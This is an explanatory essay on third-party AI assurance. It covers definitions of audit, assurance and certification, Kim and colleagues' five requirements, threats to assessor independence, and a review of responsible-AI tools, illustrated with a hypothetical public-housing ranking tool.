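# What third-party AI assurance requires, and why existing responsible-AI tools fall short

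## What third-party AI assurance and responsible-AI tools are

Third-party AI assurance is the examination of an AI system, and of how it was built and is run, by someone independent of both its developer and the organisation that uses it. It produces a stated opinion that others, such as buyers, regulators or people the system affects, can rely on. The industry is young. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the number of companies in the UK AI assurance market in 2024 at over 524, with independent third-party firms making up a fairly small part of the market.

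Responsible-AI tools are what organisations already use to build and govern AI carefully, such as documentation templates, checklists, software libraries, impact assessments and management standards. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue that these tools do not amount to assurance, and they set out five requirements for a process that would. People in the field do not agree on the terms needed to judge that argument.

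### Who does the examining

Suppose a city housing agency buys software that ranks applicants for public housing. A vendor trained it on ten years of past cases, and caseworkers offer flats to the applicants at the top of its list. Someone should check whether it ranks applicants well.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification, distinguishes first-, second- and third-party assessments. When an agency buys software, an assessment by the vendor's own data scientists is first-party. If the agency tests the software before signing the contract, that is second-party, because the agency is outside the vendor but has a customer's interest in the product. An assessment by a firm with no stake on either side is third-party. The classification depends on control, so a consultant who works on the vendor's behalf and under its control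 still counts as first party.

Writers on AI mostly agree about the first party and then part ways, largely over who pays whom. For Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, a third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves the term for organisations with no contract with the developer and moves hired firms down to second party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired firm an "external" auditor and keeps "third-party" for those whom the audited organisation did not hire. The same assessor of the housing tool can therefore carry quite different labels:

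| Who examines the housing tool | ISO/IEC | Raji and colleagues | *Addressing the regulatory gap* | *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A consultancy that the vendor pays but does not control | Third party | Third party | Second party | External, not third-party |
| A government regulator | Second party | Third party | Third party | Third party |
| A consumer group that nobody hired | Second party | Not an audit in the usual sense | Third party | Third party |

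A consultancy paid by the company it assesses is hard to classify, because financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit. Kim and colleagues count it as a third party, which they define as people external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that definition would also admit another department of the same vendor, but they contrast their approach with internal assurance and clearly mean outsiders. Under their definition, whether the fee influences an assessor's opinion has to be investigated, whereas stricter definitions exclude such a consultancy from the start.

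Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, treats an assessor's independence as a matter of degree. She judges it by how much control the developer or deployer keeps over which systems the assessor examines, which questions the assessor may ask, and whether anyone else sees the findings. Under the same kind of contract, one consultancy could be much more independent than another.

### Assurance, audit, evaluation and certification

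Cyber security and quality management borrowed the term "assurance" from accountancy before AI did, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). Under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to state a conclusion about how something measures up against set criteria. The conclusion is meant to raise the confidence of users other than the party responsible for the thing being examined.

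*The five elements*, guidance from the English chartered accountants' institute (ICAEW), lists three parties to assurance: a practitioner, a responsible party and at least one separate intended user. In the housing case, these could be the assessor, the vendor and the agency. A report that only the vendor will read doesn't meet the definition, however thorough it is. Neither does an opinion with no standard to measure against, because, as the UK government guidance puts it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance."

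Accountants also grade opinions by how much confidence readers should have in them. For *reasonable* assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for instance that the vendor has stated its error rate correctly. For *limited* assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. A reader who mistakes limited assurance for reasonable assurance will trust the housing tool more than the evidence justifies.

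ISO/IEC defines an audit as gathering information about something and objectively judging how far it meets requirements set in advance. If the agency's rules forbid using nationality in ranking, an auditor can examine the software and its data and report whether the vendor complied. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an effective external audit must reach a determination, such as pass or fail, so that others can act on it.

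*Evaluation* is a looser term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models, uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or the organisations that run them. Counting how often the housing tool puts families in urgent need in the top tenth of its list is an evaluation, even if nobody judges whether the result is good enough. The paper uses *verification* more narrowly, to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true.

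Certification is an independent body's written statement that a product, process or system meets specific requirements. The standard term for a vendor's own statement of this kind is a *declaration*. ISO's public guide *Conformity assessment* says that ISO, which publishes many of the standards, does not certify anyone; outside certification bodies do that. *Accreditation* is an authority's formal statement that a certification body is competent and impartial. In Britain that authority is UKAS, which is developing accreditation for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard.

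People often use "audit" and "assurance" interchangeably, but Kim and colleagues distinguish them in three ways. They say an audit examines a system's outcomes, usually happens after deployment, and tends to be punitive. Assurance also examines the process that produced those outcomes, can happen throughout the system's life, and aims at improvement. On this view, an audit is one large part of assurance. They take the distinction from business accounting, where they say an audit checks the records and an assurance examines how a business produces them.

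The IAASB standard instead treats an audit of historical accounts as one kind of assurance engagement and excludes consulting from assurance. Under the Carnegie Mellon definition, assessors keep working with a system's stakeholders to reduce its risks, which many accountants would consider closer to consulting. Kim and colleagues say they chose the word "assurance" for its connotations, because they want to get away from the idea of an inspection triggered after a failure.

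Others call much the same activity an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the word for an examination of both systems and company practices, throughout development and deployment. The UK government's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) found that "audit" was used for two quite different things. A compliance audit descends from the checking of financial statements, while a bias audit is a social science method in which a tester feeds inputs to a system and observes the outputs. Bogen finds that "audit", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" are often used interchangeably.

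Even accountants have not settled on terminology. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware prefers "assurance over AI" to "AI audit", because "AI audit" could equally mean a financial audit done with AI. Caseware calls its own product an "evaluation report" because "assurance" is a regulated term in many places.

It is most convenient to use "audit" for a check against set criteria and "assurance" for the wider examination around it. The UK government roadmap similarly describes auditing as one specialism within a future assurance profession. Under the roadmap, developers and deployers can also carry out assurance on their own systems, so the term "third-party" is needed to distinguish assurance done by outsiders.

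### The life of a system and the people around it

If assurance covers a system's whole life, it needs a list of what happens in that life. Kim and colleagues use seven stages. For the housing tool they run roughly as follows:

- **Value proposition:** is ranking by software better than what caseworkers do now, and what problem is it meant to solve?
- **Problem formulation:** what should the software predict? "Need" might become "likely to be homeless within a year", which is already a contestable choice.
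- **Data collection and processing:** which old cases go in, who labelled them, and how do engineers clean and link the records?
- **Statistical modelling:** what type of model do developers fit, and by what measure do they pick the best one?
- **Testing and validation:** does it perform well enough to use?
- **Deployment:** how does the ranking enter the caseworkers' actual decisions?
- **Monitoring:** does anyone notice if performance or use drifts after the first year, and what do they do then?

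Each stage has a process and an outcome. At the data stage, the process includes whether anyone asked how past caseworkers decided that a case was urgent. The outcome is the dataset, which might be missing half the records for people who had no fixed address. An assessor learns about the process mainly by interviewing people and about the outcome by looking at data, models and test results.

Kim and colleagues sort the people involved into six stakeholder groups, though one person may belong to several. *Leaders*, such as the agency's director, set goals and high-level policy. *Designers* turn policy needs into a technical problem and think about the people who will use the result; they may be product managers, housing specialists or engineers. *Developers* prepare the data and train the model. *Deployers* pilot the system and fit it into existing work. *End-users*, here the caseworkers,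 act on its output. *Impacted communities* are the applicants, their families and the groups that speak for them.

The groups come partly from an earlier review of responsible-AI tools by much of the same team, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025). That review places auditors and impact assessors among the deployers. Outside assessors have no group of their own, which makes sense because the scheme is meant to help an organisation divide up its own work.

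### The main families of tools

Kuehnert and colleagues distinguish frameworks, which describe what an organisation should aim for and why, from tools, which give a hands-on way of doing some part of it. By that definition, the management frameworks at the end of this list are not quite tools. But many organisations use them anyway, and the argument over what existing resources lack includes them.

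**Documentation templates** are forms that people fill in. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a set of questions for dataset creators about why and how they collected the data, what it contains, and what others should and should not do with it. The answers form a document that accompanies the data, so a developer at the housing vendor can learn that the old case files cover only two districts. A *model card* does the same for a trained model. The developer records its intended use, its measured performance (ideally broken down by group) and its known limits. Kuehnert and colleagues list model cards as a resource for leaders, end-users and affected communities as well as developers. Large AI companies publish similar documents, called "system cards", with new models.

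**Fairness software** is something people run. AI Fairness 360, an open-source library from IBM, takes a dataset or a model's predictions together with a label for the group each person belongs to, and returns numbers. One common measure is a ratio:

disparate impact = (share of group A selected) ÷ (share of group B selected)

If the housing tool puts 12% of disabled applicants and 20% of everyone else on the priority list, the ratio of the two rates is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment regulation, anything below 0.8 is a warning sign. The library also contains algorithms meant to shrink such gaps, for instance by weighting some training records more than others. Kuehnert and colleagues list the library among the tools for designers, though running it requires programming skills.

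**Checklists** give a team a set of items to stop and consider. Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, for organisations that want their systems to be fair, has questions covering the process from the first product idea through to monitoring. A product team that works through the items ends up with a record of what it has done and skipped, though much of the value presumably comes from the team's discussion along the way. Most checklists are for the people who build the system, but the US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework contains questions and procedures for auditors.

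**Algorithmic impact assessments** are meant to anticipate a system's wider effects on equality, human rights, data protection or the environment. In Canada's federal government, officials who plan to automate a decision complete an online questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected. Their answers produce a score and an impact level from I to IV, with stricter obligations at higher levels, such as more human involvement. Raji and colleagues note that most proposals have the organisation assess itself, even where it consults outsiders. They also find impact assessments more open-ended than audits. An audit of the housing tool compares its behaviour with stated expectations, whereas an impact assessment can examine what happens to a neighbourhood when the software sends all the most desperate families to the same estate.

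**Management frameworks** concern the organisation more than any one model. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation uses it to produce policies, named responsibilities and a register of risks, in whatever form suits it. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's standing arrangements for controlling its AI work, and an organisation that meets them can get a certificate. The certificate covers those arrangements, so the housing vendor could hold one even if nobody outside the company had ever tested the ranking. According to Kim and colleagues, both documents are intended mainly for internal use, although the Journal of Accountancy article notes that an outside auditor can also assess an organisation against either one.

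### Usability and effectiveness

A tool's *usability* is easy to confuse with its *effectiveness*. Usability is how easily the intended users can apply the tool. Kim and colleagues define effectiveness as how far one can establish a causal link between using the tool and its intended effect, such as finding a system's faults.

Suppose the housing agency adopts a one-page fairness checklist. It takes ten minutes, the wording is clear, and staff say in a survey that they like it. Every team ticks every box, including "we have considered the effect on vulnerable applicants", but nobody changes the data, the model or the way caseworkers use the list. The checklist is easy to use but has achieved nothing, and it may have done some harm if the director now believes that someone has dealt with fairness. A tool can also be too hard to use, such as a statistical test that would immediately expose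 the gap for disabled applicants but that nobody at the agency can work out how to run.

Usability and effectiveness also require different evidence. Watching a dozen people use the checklist can reveal a good deal about its usability, but testing its effectiveness requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. The study that Kim and colleagues describe as a true test would be a large undertaking. In a randomised trial, researchers would follow organisations over time, help them fix the problems found, and check whether their systems improve more than those of organisations using another method or none.

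## The requirements and the arguments for them

Kim and colleagues derive their requirements from gaps in existing tools. They want an assurance process to:

1. examine both the process by which people built a system and the outcomes of that process;
2. cover every lifecycle stage and every stakeholder group;
3. give assessors clear instructions;
4. offer concrete recommendations for improvement;
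5. come with evidence that it is usable and effective.

All five describe the assessment. None describes the assessor, so the case for using an outsider needs a separate argument.

### Process and outcomes

For the first requirement, Kim and colleagues draw on Jakob Mökander, who divides AI audits into two kinds. Process audits look at a company's governance and quality management, while technology-oriented audits look at the properties of the system itself. He found plenty of research on each kind but little exchange between the two. An auditor who sees only the model doesn't learn how the organisation around it works, and Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 work in which Abeba Birhane and colleagues give the heavy focus on model outcomes as one reason audits so rarely produce accountability.

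Good test results can hide a bad process. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" using a method from the American Civil Liberties Union. The figure did not reflect how Clearview had collected its face images, and that collection led to legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union. Conversely, a vendor of housing software could keep careful minutes of its fairness meetings and still sell a tool that ranks applicants badly.

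The main objection is that Kim and colleagues do not show that good process leads to good outcomes, as they admit. They rely on what they call a "widely accepted premise" that design and governance shape how a system behaves, and say a proper test would need long studies across many fields.

How much this matters depends on how well a process record distinguishes sound systems from faulty ones. Suppose half of all housing tools are sound, and 80% of the sound ones have a good process record. If only 20% of the faulty tools have a good record, then seeing one raises the chance that a tool is sound from 50% to 80%. If 60% of the faulty tools have one, the chance rises only to 57%. These figures are invented, and Kim and colleagues have no real ones.

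The premise is probably true of some practices. A team that checks its labels will presumably catch more bad ones than a team that doesn't. The premise is much less obvious for practices such as documenting every decision. Timing is still a good reason to look at process. The housing agency won't know for a year whether the tool picked out the people who became homeless, and it has to decide now whether to buy.

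### Every stage and every group

Earlier reviews found that responsible-AI tools focus on technical stages such as modelling and neglect influential ones such as the value proposition. Kim and colleagues also cite Anna Kawakami and colleagues' finding that existing tools often treat end-users as an afterthought. An assessment with the same gaps can mislead readers even if every statement in it is correct. For example, the housing model might predict homelessness very accurately, but caseworkers might ignore its list, or the agency might have no flats that suit the people at the top.

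But a broader assessment leaves less time to examine each part. Seven stages and six stakeholder groups make 42 combinations, so an assessor with three working weeks, or about 120 hours, has less than three hours for each, including the writing. Kim and colleagues reduce the work with a matrix showing which groups matter most at each stage, but they weight the topics within each stage equally, regardless of the system.

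Raji and colleagues want auditors to define their scope precisely, and point out that no auditor can examine an entire very large online platform alone. They suggest that an auditor could ask whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the US Fair Housing Act, rather than whether there is bias. But a scope can also be too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that badly designed assessment could miss the most consequential mechanisms of risk. Its example is New York City's law on hiring software, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

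Bogen finds that broad exploration turns up problems nobody had thought of, while a specific test against a defined threshold is better at getting someone to act. This suggests checking all the stages and groups quickly and then looking closely at whatever seems worst, which is easier to defend than examining everything in equal depth.

### Clear instructions

Many frameworks consist of principles that are easy to endorse but have no clear test. Two assessors told to check whether the housing tool is "fair" could test different things and reach opposite conclusions, and someone who read only one report wouldn't know. A vendor could also shop around for the more lenient assessor.

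Even a written code leaves room for disagreement. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and more consistent. So clear instructions probably help, but only if inspectors have learned to use them.

Detailed instructions can also make assessors worse at their work. Research on accounting standards suggests that very strict rules encourage a box-ticking "compliance mentality" and give auditors less reason to develop the skills they need for unusual cases.

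A second worry is that companies will prepare specifically for the assessment. Kim and colleagues publish their interview questions and grading criteria for organisations to use as a reference, so a vendor can learn that the top grade for monitoring requires regular interviews with affected people. Publication helps if the vendor then starts holding those interviews, but it makes the grade less meaningful if the vendor only learns what to tell the assessor. An assessor can guard against this by asking for the interview notes, which is another reason to combine process with outcomes.

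### Concrete recommendations

Kim and colleagues justify the fourth requirement mainly by pointing to the state of existing standards. They cite a field scan of AI auditing that found the available standards minimal at best, and a later study that found auditors converging on the EU AI Act and the NIST framework, both of which remain broad. They propose defining best practice for each stage at several levels, so that the criteria for the next level up serve as advice on how to improve.

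This combines a standard to measure against with recommendations for improvement. Assurance needs the standard, but it can work without the recommendations, at least for the housing agency, which mainly wants to know whether to buy the tool. A report with a clear finding and no recommendations wouldn't mislead the agency. It would frustrate the vendor, which would learn that its data work was poor but not what to do about it. The argument for recommendations therefore depends on the view that assurance should improve systems as well as inform people about them.

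Kim and colleagues based their definitions of best practice on earlier literature and their own experience of building systems. If the same criteria produce both the recommendations and the next score, an organisation that follows the recommendations will score higher whether or not its system has improved. Only outcome measures from outside the grading scheme, such as how many applicants the tool wrongly put at the bottom of the list, could show whether the system had improved.

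### Evidence that the method works

Kim and colleagues note that about two-thirds of responsible-AI tools lack even suggestive evidence that they are usable or effective. An untested method can do harm because, if it misses most faults, it will produce clean reports on faulty systems and persuade buyers to stop looking for faults.

The obvious objection is that almost nothing could meet this requirement. Kim and colleagues regard a randomised, multi-year study as a true test of effectiveness, but such a study is outside the scope of their paper, and they describe their evidence as exploratory. By the time the study ended, the systems in it would be years out of date. Governments also made financial audits compulsory long before anyone ran controlled experiments on auditors.

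Part of the question would be much easier to answer, though. Researchers could plant ten known faults in a working system's data, model and documentation, and count how many of them assessors find with each method. This wouldn't show whether organisations fix the faults afterwards, but it would identify methods that can't find them.

### Independence is missing from the list

A department inside the vendor could meet all five requirements. Kim and colleagues more or less accept this, since they call their framework "equally applicable to qualified first and second parties". Their argument for outsiders is that they have fewer conflicts of interest, which gives other people more reason to believe the result.

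The word "third-party" introduces that argument, but its definition is weak. It excludes only the team behind the system, so staff in the vendor's accounts department would qualify as third parties. The report template that Kim and colleagues provide is stricter. In it, the assessors declare that they "are required to be independent with respect to" the organisation, which the accounts staff could not honestly sign. But the template has no test of independence. The assessors do not have to state who chose or paid them, whether they own shares in the vendor or whether they used to work there.

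The ISO/IEC definition would exclude every department of the vendor, though it too leaves the fee open.

Some proponents of assurance also have interests at stake. PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the largest accounting firms, sponsors the Carnegie Mellon centre that funded part of the work by Kim and colleagues, who disclose this. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations*, published by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, records that the firm recommended to NTIA "mandatory disclosure of third-party assurance" or an explanation for its absence. Accounting firms would sell much of that assurance. None of the five requirements appears to favour them, but *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) finds that algorithmic auditing is driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices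 and venture capital, so it seems unwise to leave independence undefined.

### Threats to independence

Accountants have a more developed approach to this. Their international code of ethics names five kinds of threat, and an accountant who finds one must remove it, reduce it to an acceptable level or turn down the work.

| Threat | What goes wrong | An example from the housing case |
|---|---|---|
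| Self-interest | The assessor gains or loses by the result | The assessor hopes to sell the vendor a consulting contract |
| Self-review | The assessor judges its own earlier work | The firm that cleaned the vendor's data now grades the data |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the assessor too sympathetic | The lead assessor has reviewed the vendor every year for a decade |
| Advocacy | The assessor promotes the client's cause | The firm has lobbied the city to buy the tool |
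| Intimidation | Pressure stops the assessor from being objective | The vendor threatens to sue over a bad report |

A single rule rarely covers every conflict of interest. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by over 100 people, proposes conditions for outside organisations that work inside the leading AI companies. Under these conditions, the AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. The evaluators should also keep full editorial control. These conditions address the crudest forms of self-interest, but they still allow a flat fee and leave most other ties to a general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts.

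Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes a longer standard from the same forum, called AEF-1. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that the standard is lenient about ties to family and friends, and that donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his example, an evaluator assesses a company that his sister co-founded, and partway through she offers him a job at four times his salary. The paper is polemical and the example is exaggerated, but a longer disclosure form would easily close most of these gaps.

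Future access is the exception. An evaluator who wants the company to invite him back has a reason to be lenient, and disclosing that reason doesn't remove it. The accountants would recognise both self-interest and intimidation here, even if the company never threatens him.

### What makes an assessor credible

Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit schemes, including ones for organic labelling and nursing homes, and concluded that the label "third-party" guarantees very little. If the audited company picks and pays the auditor, decides the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and doesn't have to do much afterwards, the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable" from one the company carries out on itself.

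Two makers of hiring software came fairly close to this. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, which reviewed the documentation of a single job assessment and did not independently test the company's data or models. HireVue controlled the publicity, and people had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the results. Pymetrics helped frame the questions its own auditors would ask.

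To make auditors independent, Raji and colleagues propose having a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. They base this partly on experiments in other industries that changed who paid the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund AI assessors.

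Raji and colleagues consider *access* the most significant vulnerability in AI auditing. All the schemes they compared give auditors some way to see confidential material. In AI, however, companies have answered outside investigators with cease-and-desist letters and subpoenas, and often cite trade secrets. Raji and colleagues don't accept secrecy as a reason to refuse access, because an assessor can test a system without taking a copy. NIST, for instance, has companies run their facial recognition models through a special interface.

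The same NIST programme shows that independence and access achieve little without the right *criteria*. NIST, a government agency, had working access to the models but did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019. For years, it therefore missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Outside researchers drew attention to the problem with an audit called Gender Shades.

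*Competence* is in short supply. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* quotes a finding of a "substantial gap" between the demand for responsible-AI experts and the number available. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Raji and colleagues compared third-party schemes and found accreditation in every one where the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. They prefer accreditation to government licensing, which tends to reduce the number of practitioners and has a mixed record on quality. Several studies found that changing the licensing requirements for accountants made no meaningful difference to their work.

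One part of AI assurance now has formal rules of this kind. The 2025 standard ISO/IEC 42006 applies to bodies that certify organisations against the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors need to know, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. The general standard bars certification bodies from selling consultancy on management systems, and someone who has advised a client should normally wait at least two years before auditing it. These rules provide a real test of independence, which Kim and colleagues leave out. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, who could follow every rule without testing the housing tool itself.

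*Disclosure and follow-up* matter because companies can ignore or bury a report. Raji and colleagues want a register of audits, with summaries open either to the public or to people whose requests are approved. Disclosure can also be conditional. The US body that inspects audit firms doesn't publish certain defects if the firm fixes them within 12 months, which gives the firm a strong reason to do so. Assessors also need to repeat their audits. Later audits revealed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

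*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reaches similar conclusions from a study of the AI auditing field. Costanza-Chock and colleagues catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in or near AI auditing, received 152 survey responses and interviewed ten industry leaders. Three of their six recommendations are mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of key findings for peer review, and formal evaluation of auditors. These may partly reflect the professional interests of people who work on audits. The other three, which owe less to those interests, are that organisations notify people who are subject to an algorithm's decisions, that auditors take account of real-world harm through standard incident reports, and that the people most likely to be harmed take a direct part in the audit.

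Those last points would be missing from any list based only on financial auditing, where the people who rely on the auditor's opinion are mostly investors. CDT likewise warns that third-party assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Applicants for public housing neither commission the assessment nor read it, and a competent, independent assessor could easily complete it without meeting any of them.

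### Independence against inside knowledge

An assessor needs to be both knowledgeable and impartial, and these requirements conflict. Someone who has worked with the housing vendor for five years may know that a priority code changed its meaning halfway through the old case files, which a newcomer might never find out. Raji and colleagues describe a trade-off between bias and expertise, in which auditors who stay longer with a company understand more but also become more sympathetic. Rules that force auditors to rotate are meant to address this, but the evidence on whether they help is mixed.

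Bogen proposes matching assessors' independence to the purpose of the assessment. People with privileged access are well placed to find and manage risks early, and they leave records that others can examine. A reasonably disinterested outsider can confirm that the organisation has met expectations. Only assessors who are free to choose their own questions and publish their own conclusions can be relied on to raise issues the company would rather not discuss.

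It may also help to separate generating facts from analysing evidence, a distinction drawn by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. He thinks the two may need quite different skills, and suspects that outsiders should generate only a small part of the facts about the most dangerous systems. In the housing case, the vendor's engineers could run most of the tests while an outsider chooses the tests and interprets the results. The outsider would then have to repeat at least a few tests, or the whole opinion would rest on the vendor's word.

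Shlegeris raises a related problem about companies that refuse access. An assessor who gives them a bad score encourages openness but may be wrong about the risk. The website AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor rating for security because the company had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result. An assessor who offers a best guess instead rewards companies that have something to hide. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by including a separate rating for inadequate access in their scale, so the assessor can report the refusal without claiming to know what the company withheld.

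None of this removes the assessor's dependence on the company's goodwill. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence more, because an honest assessor could then write a harsh report without losing the next job.

### Advising and then judging the advice

Kim and colleagues want assessors to work with an organisation continually, recommend improvements and return later to check whether it has made them. Suppose the assessor tells the housing vendor to fill in missing addresses by a particular statistical method, the vendor does so, and the same assessor grades the data the next year. A bad grade would partly reflect badly on the assessor's own advice. This is the self-review threat. Meeting the fourth requirement increases it, because the more concrete a recommendation is, the more of the assessor's own work will be in the system at the next assessment.

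General advice is less of a problem. An assessor who writes "Find out which applicants have missing records and show that the ranking doesn't disadvantage them" sets a goal and leaves the method to the vendor. Financial auditors routinely point out weaknesses in a client's controls in much this way, though independence rules prevent them from helping to prepare the accounts they audit. The recommendations in the Carnegie Mellon template repeat the wording of the next grade up and are mostly general, which makes them safer but probably less useful.

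The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI companies, distinguishes assessors who evaluate safety claims from those who supplement a developer's own staff with specialist skills or extra capacity in busy periods. Both are useful, but describing the second as independent assessment overstates what the developer has bought.

Using different firms for advice and judgment would solve the problem, but the second firm would have to learn the system from scratch. A cheaper compromise is to have the same firm advise and follow up during development, when the vendor is the main reader, and bring in a new firm for the opinion the agency will rely on. Kim and colleagues don't discuss such a split.

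### Common standards and particular systems

Without common standards, nobody can compare two housing tools, and vendors can look for the assessor whose private standard suits them. Kim and colleagues make comparability one of the main arguments for their framework. But they found that assessors have to adapt the questions to different organisations, roles and stages, and they call this flexibility a necessary skill. If two assessors adapt the questions differently, their assessments become less comparable.

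Legal liability pushes towards standards that leave little room for judgment. In NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, one commenter argues that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. Where no agreed standard exists, an assessor may have to weigh many factors, which makes it more important to disclose the scope and method. An assessor worried about lawsuits will prefer "the selection ratio is above 0.8" to "the tool treats disabled applicants well", even though the agency cares about the second.

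Answering precise questions also requires reliable measurements. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, O'Shaughnessy (2026) notes that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remains notoriously difficult, and that people disagree even about what the key risks are. Fixing detailed standards now might lock in tests that measure the wrong thing.

One workable approach is to standardise how assessors reach and report an opinion, while leaving them more freedom in what they test. Bogen recommends that evaluators define the range of acceptable results before they run a test, and disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. Assessors of a housing tool and a medical tool could both do this with completely different thresholds. Readers couldn't rank the two tools, but they could see whether anyone had changed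 the thresholds after the test.

### The case for internal governance

Given these difficulties, it is reasonable to ask whether outside assessment is worth the trouble. An organisation's own staff know the system, have the data and are present when someone makes a bad decision. They can stop a launch immediately, while an outside assessor can only report the decision. Because qualified assessors are scarce, only staff could realistically look at every system an organisation runs. A lawyer at a large car company told Kim and colleagues that they could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal governance teams often know both the business and the system better.

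Outside assessors also depend on the vendor's internal work. If the vendor never recorded why it excluded certain old cases, an outsider will struggle to find out two years later, particularly once the people who made the decision have left. An hour spent improving internal records might easily be more useful than an hour of external review.

Internal assessors also don't have to assess their own work. Under SR 11-7, guidance that US bank regulators issued in 2011, the people who validate a model should generally be people who neither build nor use it and have no stake in the result. They can work for the same bank. A separate department of this kind meets the definition used by Kim and colleagues, and if it has its own budget and direct access to the board, it might be tougher than a consultancy that hopes to win the contract again.

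Raji and colleagues counter with cases where companies overruled their own experts. They write that Google dismissed researchers and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, which later became central to its products, and that Facebook reportedly suppressed internal warnings about bias and misinformation. Internal teams also tend to focus on what worries regulators and customers. A company that sells policing software, for example, will naturally listen to the police before it listens to the neighbourhoods they patrol. Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence says in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The results may therefore not be comparable with anyone else's.

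Raji and colleagues want to keep internal audits but stop people from relying on them alone. Internal governance is better placed to find problems early and fix them. However, outsiders can't tell a good internal team from one that exists for show. The vendor's validators may be excellent, but the housing agency has no way of knowing that, or whether the vendor has overruled them. Government examiners review how banks validate their models, whereas most companies that build or buy AI have no such reviewer.

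## Reviews that count what the tools cover and whether they were tested

Much of the evidence for the gaps Kim and colleagues see in existing tools comes from reviews in which researchers collected published tools, sorted them and looked for signs of testing. These reviews are good evidence that hardly anyone tests whether the tools work, but much weaker evidence that outside assessors lack tools, because the review Kim and colleagues rely on most covered tools for people inside organisations.

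### How researchers arrived at 226 tools

Kuehnert and colleagues searched the academic databases Google Scholar and Scopus for combinations of terms such as "responsible AI" and "AI assurance". They repeated the searches with "machine learning" in place of "AI" and kept the top 100 results from each search, which gave them 1,313 different papers. They then removed papers about using AI to assure other things, such as company accounts, which left 416. Stricter criteria reduced the list to 226 tools, including some from five earlier reviews.

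Kuehnert and colleagues excluded statements that were too vague to count as tools, such as "organizations should consider fairness," and methods that were too narrow, such as one for a single type of model at one stage. They also left out anything meant for governments, policymakers, and others outside the six stakeholder groups.

To check that they were sorting consistently, two of them separately labelled a small sample and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was high, at 0.88 for lifecycle stages and 0.82 for stakeholder groups. They then divided up the remaining tools.

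### Which stages and people the tools serve

The most detailed figures cover the 82 tools that came with some kind of test. Kuehnert and colleagues split the data and testing stages into two each, so they have nine stages where Kim and colleagues have seven. One tool can count towards several stages.

| Stage | Share of the 82 tools that address it |
|---|---|
| Value proposition | 17.1% |
| Problem formulation | 32.9% |
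| Data collection | 50.0% |
| Data processing | 53.7% |
| Statistical modelling | 59.8% |
| Testing | 47.6% |
| Validation | 51.2% |
| Deployment | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 26.8% |

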